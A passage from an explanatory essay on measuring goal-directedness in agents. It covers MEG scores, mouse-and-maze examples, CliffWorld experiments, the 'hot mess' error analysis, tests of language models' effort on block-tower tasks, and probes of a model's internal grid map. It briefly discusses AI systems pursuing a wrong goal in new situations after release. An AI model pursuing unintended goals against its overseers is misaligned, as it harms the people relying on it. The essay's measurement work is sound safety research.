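The difference affects predictions. Suppose a mouse chooses between two rooms and then picks one of three doors. Every door in the left room has cheese behind it, but only one in the right room does. The rooms have equal value under Baker and colleagues' rule, since a mouse that continues efficiently will get the cheese in either, but the left room has a higher value under the soft rule. Gleave and Toyer show that when each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a whole route is proportional to exp(β × its total utility). With a very large β, the model therefore spreads its predictions evenly over the four routes to cheese, three of which go through the left room.

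A mouse that always gets the cheese in this maze scores ln 6 − ln 4, or about 0.41 nats, because four of the six routes succeed. If only one route led to cheese, the same success would score ln 6, or about 1.79 nats. In a world without chance events, the score for perfect performance is −ln of the probability that random choices would do equally well. If that probability is one in a thousand, the score is about 6.9 nats. Success at harder tasks therefore scores higher, which is why MacDermott and colleagues generally found lower scores for the same kind of agent when they enlarged its goal.

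To find the best β, their algorithm repeats a few steps:

1. Choose a starting value for β.
2. Work backwards from the last decision to calculate the soft values, and turn them into a softmax policy.
3. Subtract this policy's expected utility from that of the observed policy.
4. Add a small multiple of the difference to β, and go back to step 2 until β settles.
5. Calculate the average log-probability that the final softmax policy gives to the observed actions, and subtract the figure for uniform guessing.

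In the example of the mouse that earns 0.6, the search starts at β = 0, where the model earns nothing. If the multiple in step 4 is 1, β moves to 0.6, then 0.663, then 0.683, and approaches 0.693. Predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so the search can't get stuck at a false peak. If the observed policy is optimal, β grows without limit, but the score converges to a finite value.

### Bounds, signs and causes

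The lowest score is zero, which a uniformly random policy always receives. The highest is the sum of ln k over all decisions, where k is the number of available actions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only optimal one. This maximum is 0.69 nats per decision with two actions and 3.4 with thirty. Scores from environments of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, and longer tasks allow higher scores.

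Orseau and colleagues' evidence accumulates over the whole record, whereas MEG is an average per episode. Watching the 80-per-cent mouse a thousand times makes the estimate of 0.193 more reliable but no higher, so readers can't tell from the score alone how much data it is based on.

The proof of scale invariance also covers negative multipliers, so U and −U give the same score. A mouse that avoids the cheese four times in five scores 0.193, the same as one that finds it four times in five, but its β is −ln 2 instead of ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. Somebody who loses every game of chess against weak opponents probably knows which moves are bad. But the property could mislead a safety engineer, because a nurse and a poisoner could both get a high score for the utility "keep the patients alive". The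 engineer has to check the sign of β too, or multiply the score by −1 whenever the policy does worse than random choice, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest. Everitt and colleagues use a measure that is already negative for worse-than-random performance.

MEG is also zero for any utility that the system's decisions cannot affect. A barometer's needle falls before rain, so its movements predict rain well. But moving the needle would not change the weather, so every policy for the needle gives the same chance of rain. The family then contains only the uniform policy, and the advantage over chance is zero. A score based on correlation alone might treat the barometer as pursuing rain.

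Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to this result. They take the cheese out of the maze, so every path is equally good, and argue that wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from looking for cheese. By their argument, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. But every mouse in the empty maze scores zero, the lowest possible MEG value, so none counts as pursuing cheese. The example does show that a mouse searching an empty maze for cheese gets the same score as one with no interest in cheese. The observer has to put cheese in the maze to tell them apart.

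Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the verdict may depend on whether the modeller counts the mouse's moves as affecting the utility. But the score is zero under the definition even if the diagram contains an arrow from the move to the outcome. Both moves lead to the same utility, so only one level of expected utility is attainable.

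MEG depends less on how a modeller draws the diagram than earlier work did. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) defined an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when somebody changes how its environment works. Their algorithm needs labels for the variables that describe those workings, such as the one that sets how likely the cheese is to be on the left. MacDermott and colleagues, inspired by this work, showed that the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example with those labels but not without them. MEG gives the same score in both versions, and that score is a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no.

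### When nobody knows the goal

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. MacDermott and colleagues mention a content recommender that might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases, the observer specifies a class of utility functions, calculates MEG for each and takes the highest score.

One way to specify the class of utility functions is to choose target variables and include every function that depends only on them. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can effectively prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or be indifferent. The first two preferences give equal scores because of the symmetry between U and −U, and indifference always gives zero. The 80-per-cent mouse therefore still scores 0.193.

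Adding variables to the target can reveal more goal-directedness. If the observer also includes the side on which the cheese appeared, the class contains utility functions that value cheese on the left much more than cheese on the right. These fit the lopsided mouse, which never misses on the left, so its score can rise from 0.193 to almost 0.357. The score of the mouse that succeeds equally often on both sides remains 0.193.

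Systems that follow instructions also need a rich target, because their goal depends on the instruction. A robot might go left or right as its user tells it to, with each instruction equally common. If the target is only where the robot ends up, its score is zero, because it goes to each side half the time, as it would at random. If the target includes the instruction, the utility function "be where the user said" predicts every move, and the score is 0.693. But if the target includes the system's own actions, the score is meaningless, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of acting exactly as it does.

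### Distant goals leave traces nearby

Some of the goals that matter most lie far in the future, and an observer can't wait to see whether the system achieves them. MacDermott and colleagues proved a theorem that helps. Suppose a system's decisions D influence a distant outcome T only through some intermediate variables S, so that anybody who knows S learns nothing more about T from knowing D. Then

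MEG towards T ≤ MEG towards S

The proof converts a goal for the distant variables into one for the intermediate variables. For example, a mouse wants food in the evening, and its chance of being fed is 0.7 if it is in the kitchen at noon and 0.1 if it is in the garden. If the kitchen is assigned a utility of 0.7 and the garden 0.1, every policy earns the same expected utility from the rooms as from the food, so the two goals produce the same family of models and the same score. Some other utility function over the rooms might predict the mouse's behavior better, so the score for S can be higher.

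The condition is easy to violate. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.693 towards cheese but zero towards its own final position, because it ends up on the left and the right equally often. The condition fails for position alone because the location of the cheese affects both the mouse's move and whether the move succeeds, so an observer who knows only the position can still learn about the outcome from other variables. If S includes both the position and the location of the cheese, the condition holds and the score is at least 0.693.

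The theorem implies that an agent with a goal for next week must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the complete state of the world tomorrow as towards that goal. An observer can therefore look for evidence of goal-directedness in tomorrow's state without guessing the final goal. But a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't reveal what goal the system has for next week, or whether it has one, because many different goals require the same means, such as money or access to a computer.

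### What an observer needs to compute it

The observer needs a simulator or some other way to run different policies in the environment and measure the results, though not an explicit causal diagram. A recording of behaviour isn't enough, because step 3 of the algorithm compares the observed policy with softmax policies that may never have been followed, and the observer has to find out how much utility they would achieve. This is easy in a small grid, and MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, but they warn that the calculation may be intractable in settings with many variables.

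Other agents make the environment harder to simulate. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse, so that each animal's best move depends on what the other will do, and argue that this mutual influence makes the measurement computationally intractable. Ziebart and colleagues met a similar problem in a game of pursuit on a grid. If the other players' policies are known, an observer can treat them as part of the environment and analyse one agent as usual. If the observer has to infer everybody's policy at once, the search no longer has a single peak, so they used an approximate method that updates one player at a time. The objection is therefore serious for an observer who has only watched the mice, but less so for one who can run the second mouse in a simulator.

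An observer who doesn't have the full policy can estimate the score by averaging over recorded episodes. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, which is true for a fixed model but not when β is fitted to the same episodes. A mouse that chooses a side by coin toss has a true score of zero, but over ten trials it will usually choose one side slightly more often. The fitted β will reflect this imbalance, so the estimated score averages about 0.05 nats. The error shrinks with more episodes, but it is likely to be larger when the observer also searches through many utility functions for the best fit.

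Searching through utility functions can also cause the opposite error, a score that is too low. For an unknown goal, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its weights together with β. The objective then has many local maxima, and the search may stop at a low one, which gives only a lower bound on the true score.

In one of their own experiments, they trained an agent to reach a single goal square in a windy grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. The agent scored 37.8 towards the reward that defined this task. The search over neural networks should have found a utility function that scored at least as high, since a network with 256 hidden units can presumably represent such a simple reward, but its average score was only 34.3. They could see how far the search fell short because they already knew a goal that scored higher. With an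 unfamiliar system, a low score could mean that the system pursues no goal defined over the chosen variables, or that the search failed to find its goal.

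## What happens to the scores when a system is noisy or only partly competent?

A low score may also mean that a system has a goal but is bad at pursuing it. Animals and machines slip, misjudge where things are and stop planning too soon. A detector that classified systems as goalless because of these failures would miss many agents.

### How quickly slips lower the score

The simplest case is the mouse that chooses once between left and right and goes towards the cheese with probability p. Its MEG score is

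MEG = ln 2 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of its choice in nats

| Success rate | MEG per decision (nats) | Decisions needed for 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.368 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 16 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 37 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 149 |

Three nats is a likelihood ratio of about 20. The last column gives the number of decisions needed for the average evidence to reach that level, but individual records vary a lot. Roughly one in ten records of 149 decisions by a 60-per-cent mouse would still favour the coin toss.

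When p is close to one half, the score is about 2(p − 0.5)², so halving a mouse's advantage over chance quarters its score, as the drop from 0.082 to 0.020 shows. The practical effects of a goal don't shrink as fast. A trading program that predicts the direction of a price correctly 51 per cent of the time scores only 0.0002 nats per decision, but over a million equal bets it would win about 20,000 more than it lost, and the evidence would add up to about 200 nats. Anyone who looked only at the average per decision would miss both the strong evidence that the program favours profitable trades and the money it makes from them.

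### Noise near a cliff

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, one mistake can change the value of later decisions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests this in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. It receives +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere, and 30% of the time wind pushes it one square further up than its chosen move would. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for epsilon-greedy policies with different values of ε, the share of random moves. They did this for both the grid's own reward and a utility function that a neural network fitted to the behaviour.

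| ε | MEG towards the grid's reward | MEG towards a fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall by about nine tenths as ε rises from 0.1 to 0.5. But the fitted score starts much higher, so an agent that acts at random half the time (ε = 0.5) still has a fitted score of 2.9, which is more than the 2.4 that an agent with ε = 0.1 scores towards the actual reward. An observer who doesn't know the goal has only the fitted score, and so would not notice how badly the noisier agent does at its task.

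The table has no row for ε = 0 because the 37.8 that an optimal policy scored in the same grid comes from a separate experiment on task difficulty. The detailed settings of both experiments are in the code, not the paper, so the drop from 37.8 to 2.4 may reflect a difference in settings as well as the noise.

A smaller example suggests why the two columns differ so much. A mouse can stay on a safe floor, with utility 0, or step onto a narrow ledge and take five more steps to reach some cheese, with utility 10. At each of those five steps it either moves forward or falls off, and a fall has utility −46. A mouse that never slips should take the ledge. A mouse that aims for the cheese but makes the wrong move one time in five at every decision, including the first, reaches it 26 per cent of the time and falls 54 per cent of the time, so its average utility is −22.1. A mouse that tosses a coin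 at every decision also averages −22.1, because it almost never reaches the cheese but stays off the ledge half the time.

MEG towards a known utility function depends only on the average utility a policy earns, so our mouse scores almost zero even though four out of five of its moves are in the right direction. A fitted utility function can give each square of the ledge its own value and make a fall only slightly bad. It then predicts every move with the correct probability, and the score is about 0.71 nats per run. This score correctly reflects that the mouse's movements are far from random, but it relies on treating the mouse as nearly indifferent to falling.

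Slips beside the cliff probably have a similar effect in CliffWorld and might also explain the small rise in the middle column between ε = 0.8 and ε = 0.9. A clumsy agent that keeps heading along the cliff could do worse than one that wanders at random, and MEG scores performance below chance the same way as performance above it.

### A wolf that wanders

People also find it harder to detect a goal when an agent pursues it less directly. In a 2009 study of how people see one moving shape as chasing another, the psychologists Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl varied "chasing subtlety", which *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task* defines as how far the chaser deviates from a direct, "heat-seeking" path. In one version of the task, a "sheep" has to escape from a "wolf" that moves among similar-looking distractors.

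According to Yale Scientific, a wolf that chased the sheep directly was easy to detect and evade, while one that chased it very indirectly was hard to detect but unlikely to catch it. The wolf was most dangerous between these extremes, where it was still hard to detect but gradually closed in.

We can see why with a simple model. Suppose the wolf chooses each new heading at random from all directions within an angle θ of the straight line to the sheep. With θ in degrees, each heading then gives ln(180/θ) nats of evidence that the wolf is chasing the sheep rather than heading in any direction at random. We can also calculate the wolf's average speed towards the sheep.

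| Largest deviation θ | Evidence per heading (nats) | Share of speed towards the sheep |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.79 | 95% |
| 60° | 1.10 | 83% |
| 90° | 0.69 | 64% |
| 120° | 0.41 | 41% |
| 150° | 0.18 | 19% |

As the noise increases from 30 to 90 degrees, the evidence per heading falls by about 60 per cent, but the speed of approach falls by only a third. Moderate noise therefore reduces a pursuer's detectability more than its effectiveness. If the same holds for other systems, a detector of near-optimal behaviour would miss some of the agents that matter most.

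An ideal observer who watched only the wolf would still gather 3 nats from three headings at 60 degrees. The task is probably hard for people because they have to check many shapes at once, and the recent chase-detection experiment tests an attention-based model of this kind. People also use information that the path does not contain. When Scholl and Gao replaced the circles with arrowheads, players escaped more easily if the arrowheads pointed in the direction of travel than if they pointed sideways or at random. A score calculated only from positions would be the same in all three cases.

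### Slips and false beliefs

The mistakes discussed so far have been random. Mistakes can also be systematic, for instance when an agent has a false belief or doesn't look far enough ahead, and systematic mistakes affect the scores quite differently.

Suppose a maze has two arms, with cheese in one and water in the other. Over ten trials, the cheese is on the left five times and on the right five times. Four mice want the cheese. The first always chooses the correct arm. The second chooses the wrong arm twice, once when the cheese is on the left and once when it is on the right. The third believes that the cheese is always on the left. The fourth follows the smell of the cheese, but a draught carries the smell out of the wrong arm.

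We can score each mouse in three ways. For the goal posterior, the observer compares "wants cheese" with "wants water", considers them equally likely in advance and assumes that a mouse makes a mistake one time in five. For the agent-device posterior, the agent hypothesis allows either goal with an unknown error rate, and the device hypothesis is that the mouse turns left with a fixed but unknown probability. The third score, in the last column, is the MEG score towards cheese.

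| Mouse | Cheese found | P(wants cheese) | P(agent) | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 of 10 | 0.999999 | 0.996 | 0.693 |
| Slips at random | 8 of 10 | 0.9998 | 0.85 | 0.193 |
| Believes cheese is always on the left | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Misled by the draught | 0 of 10 | 0.000001 | 0.996 | 0.693 |

Random slips reduce all three scores, but more trials can make up for this in the two posteriors. If the proportion of slips stays the same, 100 trials raise the odds in favour of an agent from 5.6 to 1 to about 190 million to 1. For the same reason, Orseau and colleagues' test still identified the triangle that took 66 steps over a 36-step route as an agent.

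More trials strengthen the evidence against agency for the mouse that believes the cheese is always on the left, because it behaves exactly like a device that always turns left. After 100 trials, the odds favour the device by about 10^29 to 1. If the observer instead uses MEG to search for a goal defined over where the mouse ends up, the score rises from 0 to 0.693, because wanting to be on the left predicts every move, but that goal doesn't involve cheese.

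The mouse misled by the draught is the most worrying of the four for an observer. Every agency score is at its maximum, but the goal posterior favours the wrong goal by a million to one. The only sign of the error in MEG is that the best-fitting rationality parameter is negative, which would normally mean that the mouse avoids cheese. Baker and colleagues' later model, which infers beliefs together with desires, could infer the correct goal, but only if the observer knew about the draught and included it in the model.

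*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies a similar distinction to the errors of AI models by splitting them into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

In a multiple-choice test, bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to answer inconsistently. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. To calculate it for the mice, we can count cheese as 1 and water as 0. The mouse that slips has an average result of 0.8, so its squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20, or 80 per cent. Both mice with false beliefs always do the same thing in the same situation, so their error-incoherence is zero.

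The paper tests the "hot mess" theory of intelligence, which the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023. According to this theory, more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe as pursuing a single goal. In the paper's synthetic environment, variance came to dominate as the models grew larger. If the same happens in real systems, agency scores could fall on hard tasks even as the systems become more capable.

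*The Hot Mess of AI* interprets failures that are mostly bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and compares failures that are mostly variance to industrial accidents. This distinction is useful for anticipating the kind of harm to expect, but less reliable for inferring goals. The mouse misled by the draught makes only biased errors, even though it has the right objective, which is to reach the cheese. The slipping mouse has the same objective, but most of its error is variance.

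### Planners that make mistakes

A better model of how agents go wrong would help an observer recognise the goal behind a failed attempt. The exponential rule that Baker and colleagues used treats all mistakes as noise in choosing actions. It handles irreversible mistakes especially badly. An action that puts the goal out of reach has an expected value of minus infinity, so the rule gives it a probability of zero, and a single such mistake makes the observer rule out the true goal.

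*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) treats mistakes as part of the planning instead. Children as young as 18 months can tell what an adult is trying to do from a failed attempt, and then help. The paper's aim was to give machines the same ability.

The model agent searches for a while, carries out the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The length of each search is random. After each state it examines, the agent continues with probability q or counts one failure, and it stops after r failures. With q = 0.95 and r = 2, it examines 38 states on average.

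The search is also noisy. The agent estimates the total cost f of reaching the goal through each possible next state by adding the cost so far to a rough guess of the remaining distance. It then picks a state to explore with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). If two states have estimated costs of 10 and 12, it explores the first 88 per cent of the time when γ is 1, but only 62 per cent of the time when γ is 4.

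To infer a goal, the observer runs this model many times alongside the real agent:

1. Start with a large set of guesses, each of which assigns the agent a goal.
2. At each new observation, extend the plan in a guess only if that plan has run out or no longer fits the situation.
3. Weight each guess by how well it predicted the observation.
4. When a few guesses have most of the weight, drop the poor ones and copy the good ones. Then vary the copies by trying goals close to the agent's latest position, or by planning again from the point where a guess went wrong.

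The total weight of the guesses that share a goal approximates that goal's posterior probability. The observer also saves a great deal of work by not solving the whole problem in advance for every possible goal.

In one example, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem instead of first collecting two more keys, and can then never reach the gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method still identifies the blue gem as the goal. They report that the method was more accurate than a Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning baseline, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

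This is an improvement for agents that plan too little, but it doesn't help with the mouse in the draught, because the modelled agent always plans from the true state of the world. The researchers also had to supply the rules of each puzzle and the possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) builds on this work and addresses the need to supply goals by generating candidates from the bottom up and filtering them with Bayes' rule.

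The extra flexibility makes agency harder to detect, because a planner that may stop searching at any point could produce many of the same false starts as a random process or a simple device. The observer also has to average over q, r and γ, just as Orseau and colleagues averaged over the unknown error rate, and each average lowers the likelihood of the goal hypothesis. The model is therefore most useful where failures follow a pattern that only limited planning would produce, such as walking up to a locked door and then going back for the key.

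### Measuring effort against ability

Suppose two mice each find the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A separate test shows that the first has poor eyesight and can tell which side the cheese is on only 80 per cent of the time. The second can always tell but sometimes doesn't bother to look. MEG gives both a score of 0.193, though only the first mouse does as well as it can.

Everitt and colleagues wanted to separate these cases. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

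GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance)

The mouse with poor eyesight scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1, and the careless one scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Unlike MEG, this measure is linear, so halving a system's margin above chance halves its score.

The hard part is to find out what a system could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A language model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

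- build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them
- given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers as equal as possible
- plan those two towers and also build them, in a world where one action in five goes wrong and one message in five contains a distracting passage from Wikipedia
- do all of this without being told the heights

The researchers tested each skill separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They then combined the errors from these tests in 10,000 simulations to estimate how well a model would do on the whole task if it used its skills fully.

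The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower.

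The measure also gave high scores for imperfect work. No model solved the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did nearly as well as their separate skills predicted. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about them. Ranking them by how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down gave a mostly similar order. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to raise its performance to the level its skills predicted.

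Another possible explanation is that models do worse in long conversations. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the separate steps within one conversation. The models generally did better than when they worked through the whole task on their own, so length cannot be the full explanation.

The method depends on short tasks needing less motivation than long ones. A model that made no effort on either would seem to have little skill and to use all of it, so it could score 1. The ratio also becomes unstable for weak systems. If a mouse can identify the correct side 55 per cent of the time, it scores 0.4 when it succeeds 52 per cent of the time and 0.8 when it succeeds 54 per cent of the time, and it would take thousands of trials to tell those two success rates apart.

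Everitt and colleagues measured only whether models pursued the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may also train models to keep their answers short, and a model pursuing that goal would take fewer measurements. The measure works well for testing how hard a system tries at a known task, but it can't show that a system with an unknown goal is an agent.

### Looking for the map inside

Examining a system's internal states is another way to tell a wrong belief from a missing goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a complete text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square in as few moves as possible.

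It made the best move 97 per cent of the time on grids 7 squares wide but only 79 per cent on grids 15 squares wide. It was always right when there were no obstacles, but its accuracy fell to 67 per cent in dense mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the errors depended on how hard the grid was.

At least some of the errors were systematic. When the researchers placed a key in the grid and a locked door across the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. An epsilon-greedy model of its mistakes would not capture this pattern, because it assigns the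 same probability to every wrong move.

To look for the model's beliefs, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the language model's internal activations. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It did poorly with walls, but on average it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The resulting map was imprecise but good enough to show roughly which way to go.

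The researchers then calculated the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. They concluded that a substantial part of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a promising way to explain errors, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Each square offers only four moves, often with more than one best, so even an arbitrarily distorted map would make some wrong moves optimal. If the model acted on the decoded map, that map should also predict its moves better than the real grid does. It predicted them slightly worse, with 82.5 per cent of moves optimal on the decoded map and about 87 per cent on the real one.

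Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe's blurred output, which they had reduced to a single position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But adding candidates can only increase the number of moves that count as optimal, so some of that improvement was guaranteed.

A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the model moves differently. The researchers took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and inserted them into the original run. Replacing the activations in one layer at a time did not change the chosen move in any of 456 attempts, but replacing them in all layers at once always did. The probe had decoded its map from a single layer, so these results don't show that the model used that map to choose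 its moves. A wrong move that fits the map may have come from something else, such as a tendency to move toward a useless key.

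## How do the scores treat narrow systems and unfamiliar situations?

A system can pursue its goal without error and still be narrow, because it has few goals, meets few situations or has few available actions. Having only one goal doesn't lower a chess program's scores, because they measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, not how many goals the program could take up. A system that meets few situations is harder to classify, since a short list of reflexes can describe everything it does. A system with few available actions can provide little evidence of any kind, because a choice between k actions adds at most ln k nats to MEG.

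### Four narrow systems

The table gives rough figures for four systems, using Orseau and colleagues' agent-device test and MEG towards the goal each system seems to have.

| System | Agent or device? | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, 100 readings | Agent with probability 0.93, or 0.50 | 69 |
| Go network without search, one game | Agent, by about 194 nats | 0.69 or 13.8 |
| Cruise control, one minute | Close to a tie | Up to 1,800 |
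| Prisoner with two useless buttons | Device, by about 50,000 to 1 | 0 |

The thermostat reads the temperature 50 times when the room is colder than the setting and 50 times when it is warmer, and it always switches the heater correctly. If every mistake would take the room further from the setting, it gets the maximum MEG score of 100 ln 2. The agent-device test gives a less clear result. A thermostat can follow only four fixed rules: heat always, never, only when the room is cold, or only when it is warm. Each rule is also the best way to pursue some goal, such as a hot room or a room near the setting. Orseau and colleagues' mixtures give a probability of 0.93 that the thermostat is an agent, but only because their agents have a single error rate while their devices have a separate one for each situation. If the devices also have a single error rate, the two hypotheses make identical predictions,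 and the probability stays at 0.50 however long anyone watches. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe this as a general weakness of tests based on compression. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, no goal can be much shorter to state than the behaviour itself.

The Go network also has one goal, but it meets an enormous number of positions. A table of reflexes with an entry for each position would be useless, because most positions never recur. If the network makes 100 moves with 200 legal options each, an observer using the table would need 530 nats to describe them, no better than chance. An observer who assumes the network is trying to win could instead use a strong Go program as the planner. If the network picks that program's best move half the time, this observer can describe the same moves in about 336 nats.

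However, the network is itself a device, and a list of its weights would predict every move. Four million weights of 16 bits each take 64 million bits to state, so the list would become a better description than the goal after about 130,000 games. The verdict of "agent" therefore holds for a few thousand games but not indefinitely. The network's MEG score towards winning also depends on the opponent. Against an opponent that always answers a position in the same way and always loses to the network, the network scores 0.69 for the game if random moves would win half the time, and 13.8 if they would win one time in a million.

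The cruise control holds a car at 100 km/h by setting the throttle to one of 20 positions ten times a second. Its maximum MEG score is 600 ln 20, or about 1,800 nats, a minute, far above the Go network's score for a whole game. Doubling the number of updates per second would double this maximum without changing how the car drives. The actual score would be lower than the maximum because neighbouring throttle positions work almost equally well. The agent-device test comes close to a tie because the goal and the control formula take about equally long to state. Control engineers have long known that when a machine responds linearly and the penalty for an error grows with its square, the best policy is a short linear formula.

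The prisoner is a capable person locked in a cell with two buttons, neither of which is connected to anything. MEG is zero because no choice affects any outcome. If the prisoner presses the left button 20 times out of boredom, the agent hypothesis predicts this no better than a coin toss, since both buttons serve every goal equally well. The device hypothesis can fit the habit, so it predicts the presses much better. With only one button, both hypotheses would predict every press with certainty, so the probability that the prisoner is an agent would not change. Everitt and colleagues' ratio of actual to possible performance would be zero divided by zero.

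Some of these results would hold in other settings. The thermostat and the cruise control do better than chance at their goals at any sampling rate, and no short list of reflexes will predict the Go network's moves as well as the goal of winning does. But the thermostat's score of 0.93, the cruise control's lead over the Go network and the prisoner's score of zero depend on how the observer set up the comparison. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* recommends treating MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a system has no goal. On that reading, the prisoner's zero is correct, because choosing between two buttons that do nothing provides no evidence about anyone's goals.

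### Why easy goals leave little evidence

A goal can also be so easy to reach that success is weak evidence of agency. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, the windy grid of 40 squares, by enlarging the goal from one square to a strip of up to four along the top row and the back column. For each size, they calculated an optimal policy's MEG towards the actual reward and towards a utility function that a neural network fitted to the behaviour.

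| Squares in the goal | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies are optimal for their own reward, yet the second column falls by half. When more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is trying to. Without chance events, a drop from 37.8 to 21.4 would mean that random choices were about 13 million times as likely to match the best performance. The wind makes that figure approximate here.

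The paper describes the score as falling when the task gets easier, but the score rises again when the goal grows from three squares to four. The paper does not explain this, and a single rise in a small experiment may not mean much. It may happen because an optimal policy's score depends on how many other policies are equally good, and a larger goal can reduce that number. A mouse with cheese four steps away on each side can go either way, so moving left first scores zero. With a third piece of cheese two steps to the left, an efficient mouse has to go left, and the same move scores 0.69.

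The scores in the last column stay between 32 and 36 because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behaviour well, and few policies score highly on it. These figures are lower bounds, but a larger problem is that the fitted goal is narrower than the real one, which nothing in the original grid could reveal. If the nearest squares were walled off, an observer who accepted the fitted goal would expect the agent to keep trying to reach them, but the agent would actually go to the next ones along the strip.

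### Past behaviour and new situations

MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations a policy reaches. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, two nearly identical policies can therefore get very different scores. Imagine a maze with two wings, each with 20 two-way forks and a piece of cheese down one branch of every fork. Two mice always choose correctly in the left wing and choose at random in the right wing. They follow the same rule at 40 of the 41 choice points and differ only at the entrance, where one always turns left and the other always turns right. The first mouse finds all 20 pieces and scores 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats. The second finds ten on average, as many as it would by choosing at random everywhere, and scores zero.

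This limit matters most when the concern is what a system will do in a situation that nobody has seen. People who warn about AI risk usually predict that a system will do something new and disastrous after its release because it pursues the wrong goal. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that this explanation is incomplete if having a goal only means that the intentional stance predicts the system reliably. The stance has worked in the circumstances observed so far, none of which involved human extinction, and someone still has to explain why it would work in circumstances that do. He thought the explanation would have to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside, trends across many systems or the kinds of solution that training tends to favour.

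The essay's author answered that an observer can also require an intentional description to predict behaviour in new situations. To build such a description, the observer would need assumptions about the system's architecture and training. The author thinks these assumptions explain why the predictions carry over, but that the intentional stance still defines what an agent is. Another commenter agreed with Shah and added that the stance gives no guidance about what to do about AI risk. A third wanted the concept of an agent to include some inner workings, such as the ability to model alternatives. A metal ball that somebody steers with a magnet can look like an agent from outside, but it can't model alternatives.

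The author defends the definition fairly in this reply but concedes Shah's practical point. A high score in familiar conditions is a reason to expect goal-seeking elsewhere only if the observer has another reason to think the system will pursue the same goal there.

### Which actions can an observer rule out?

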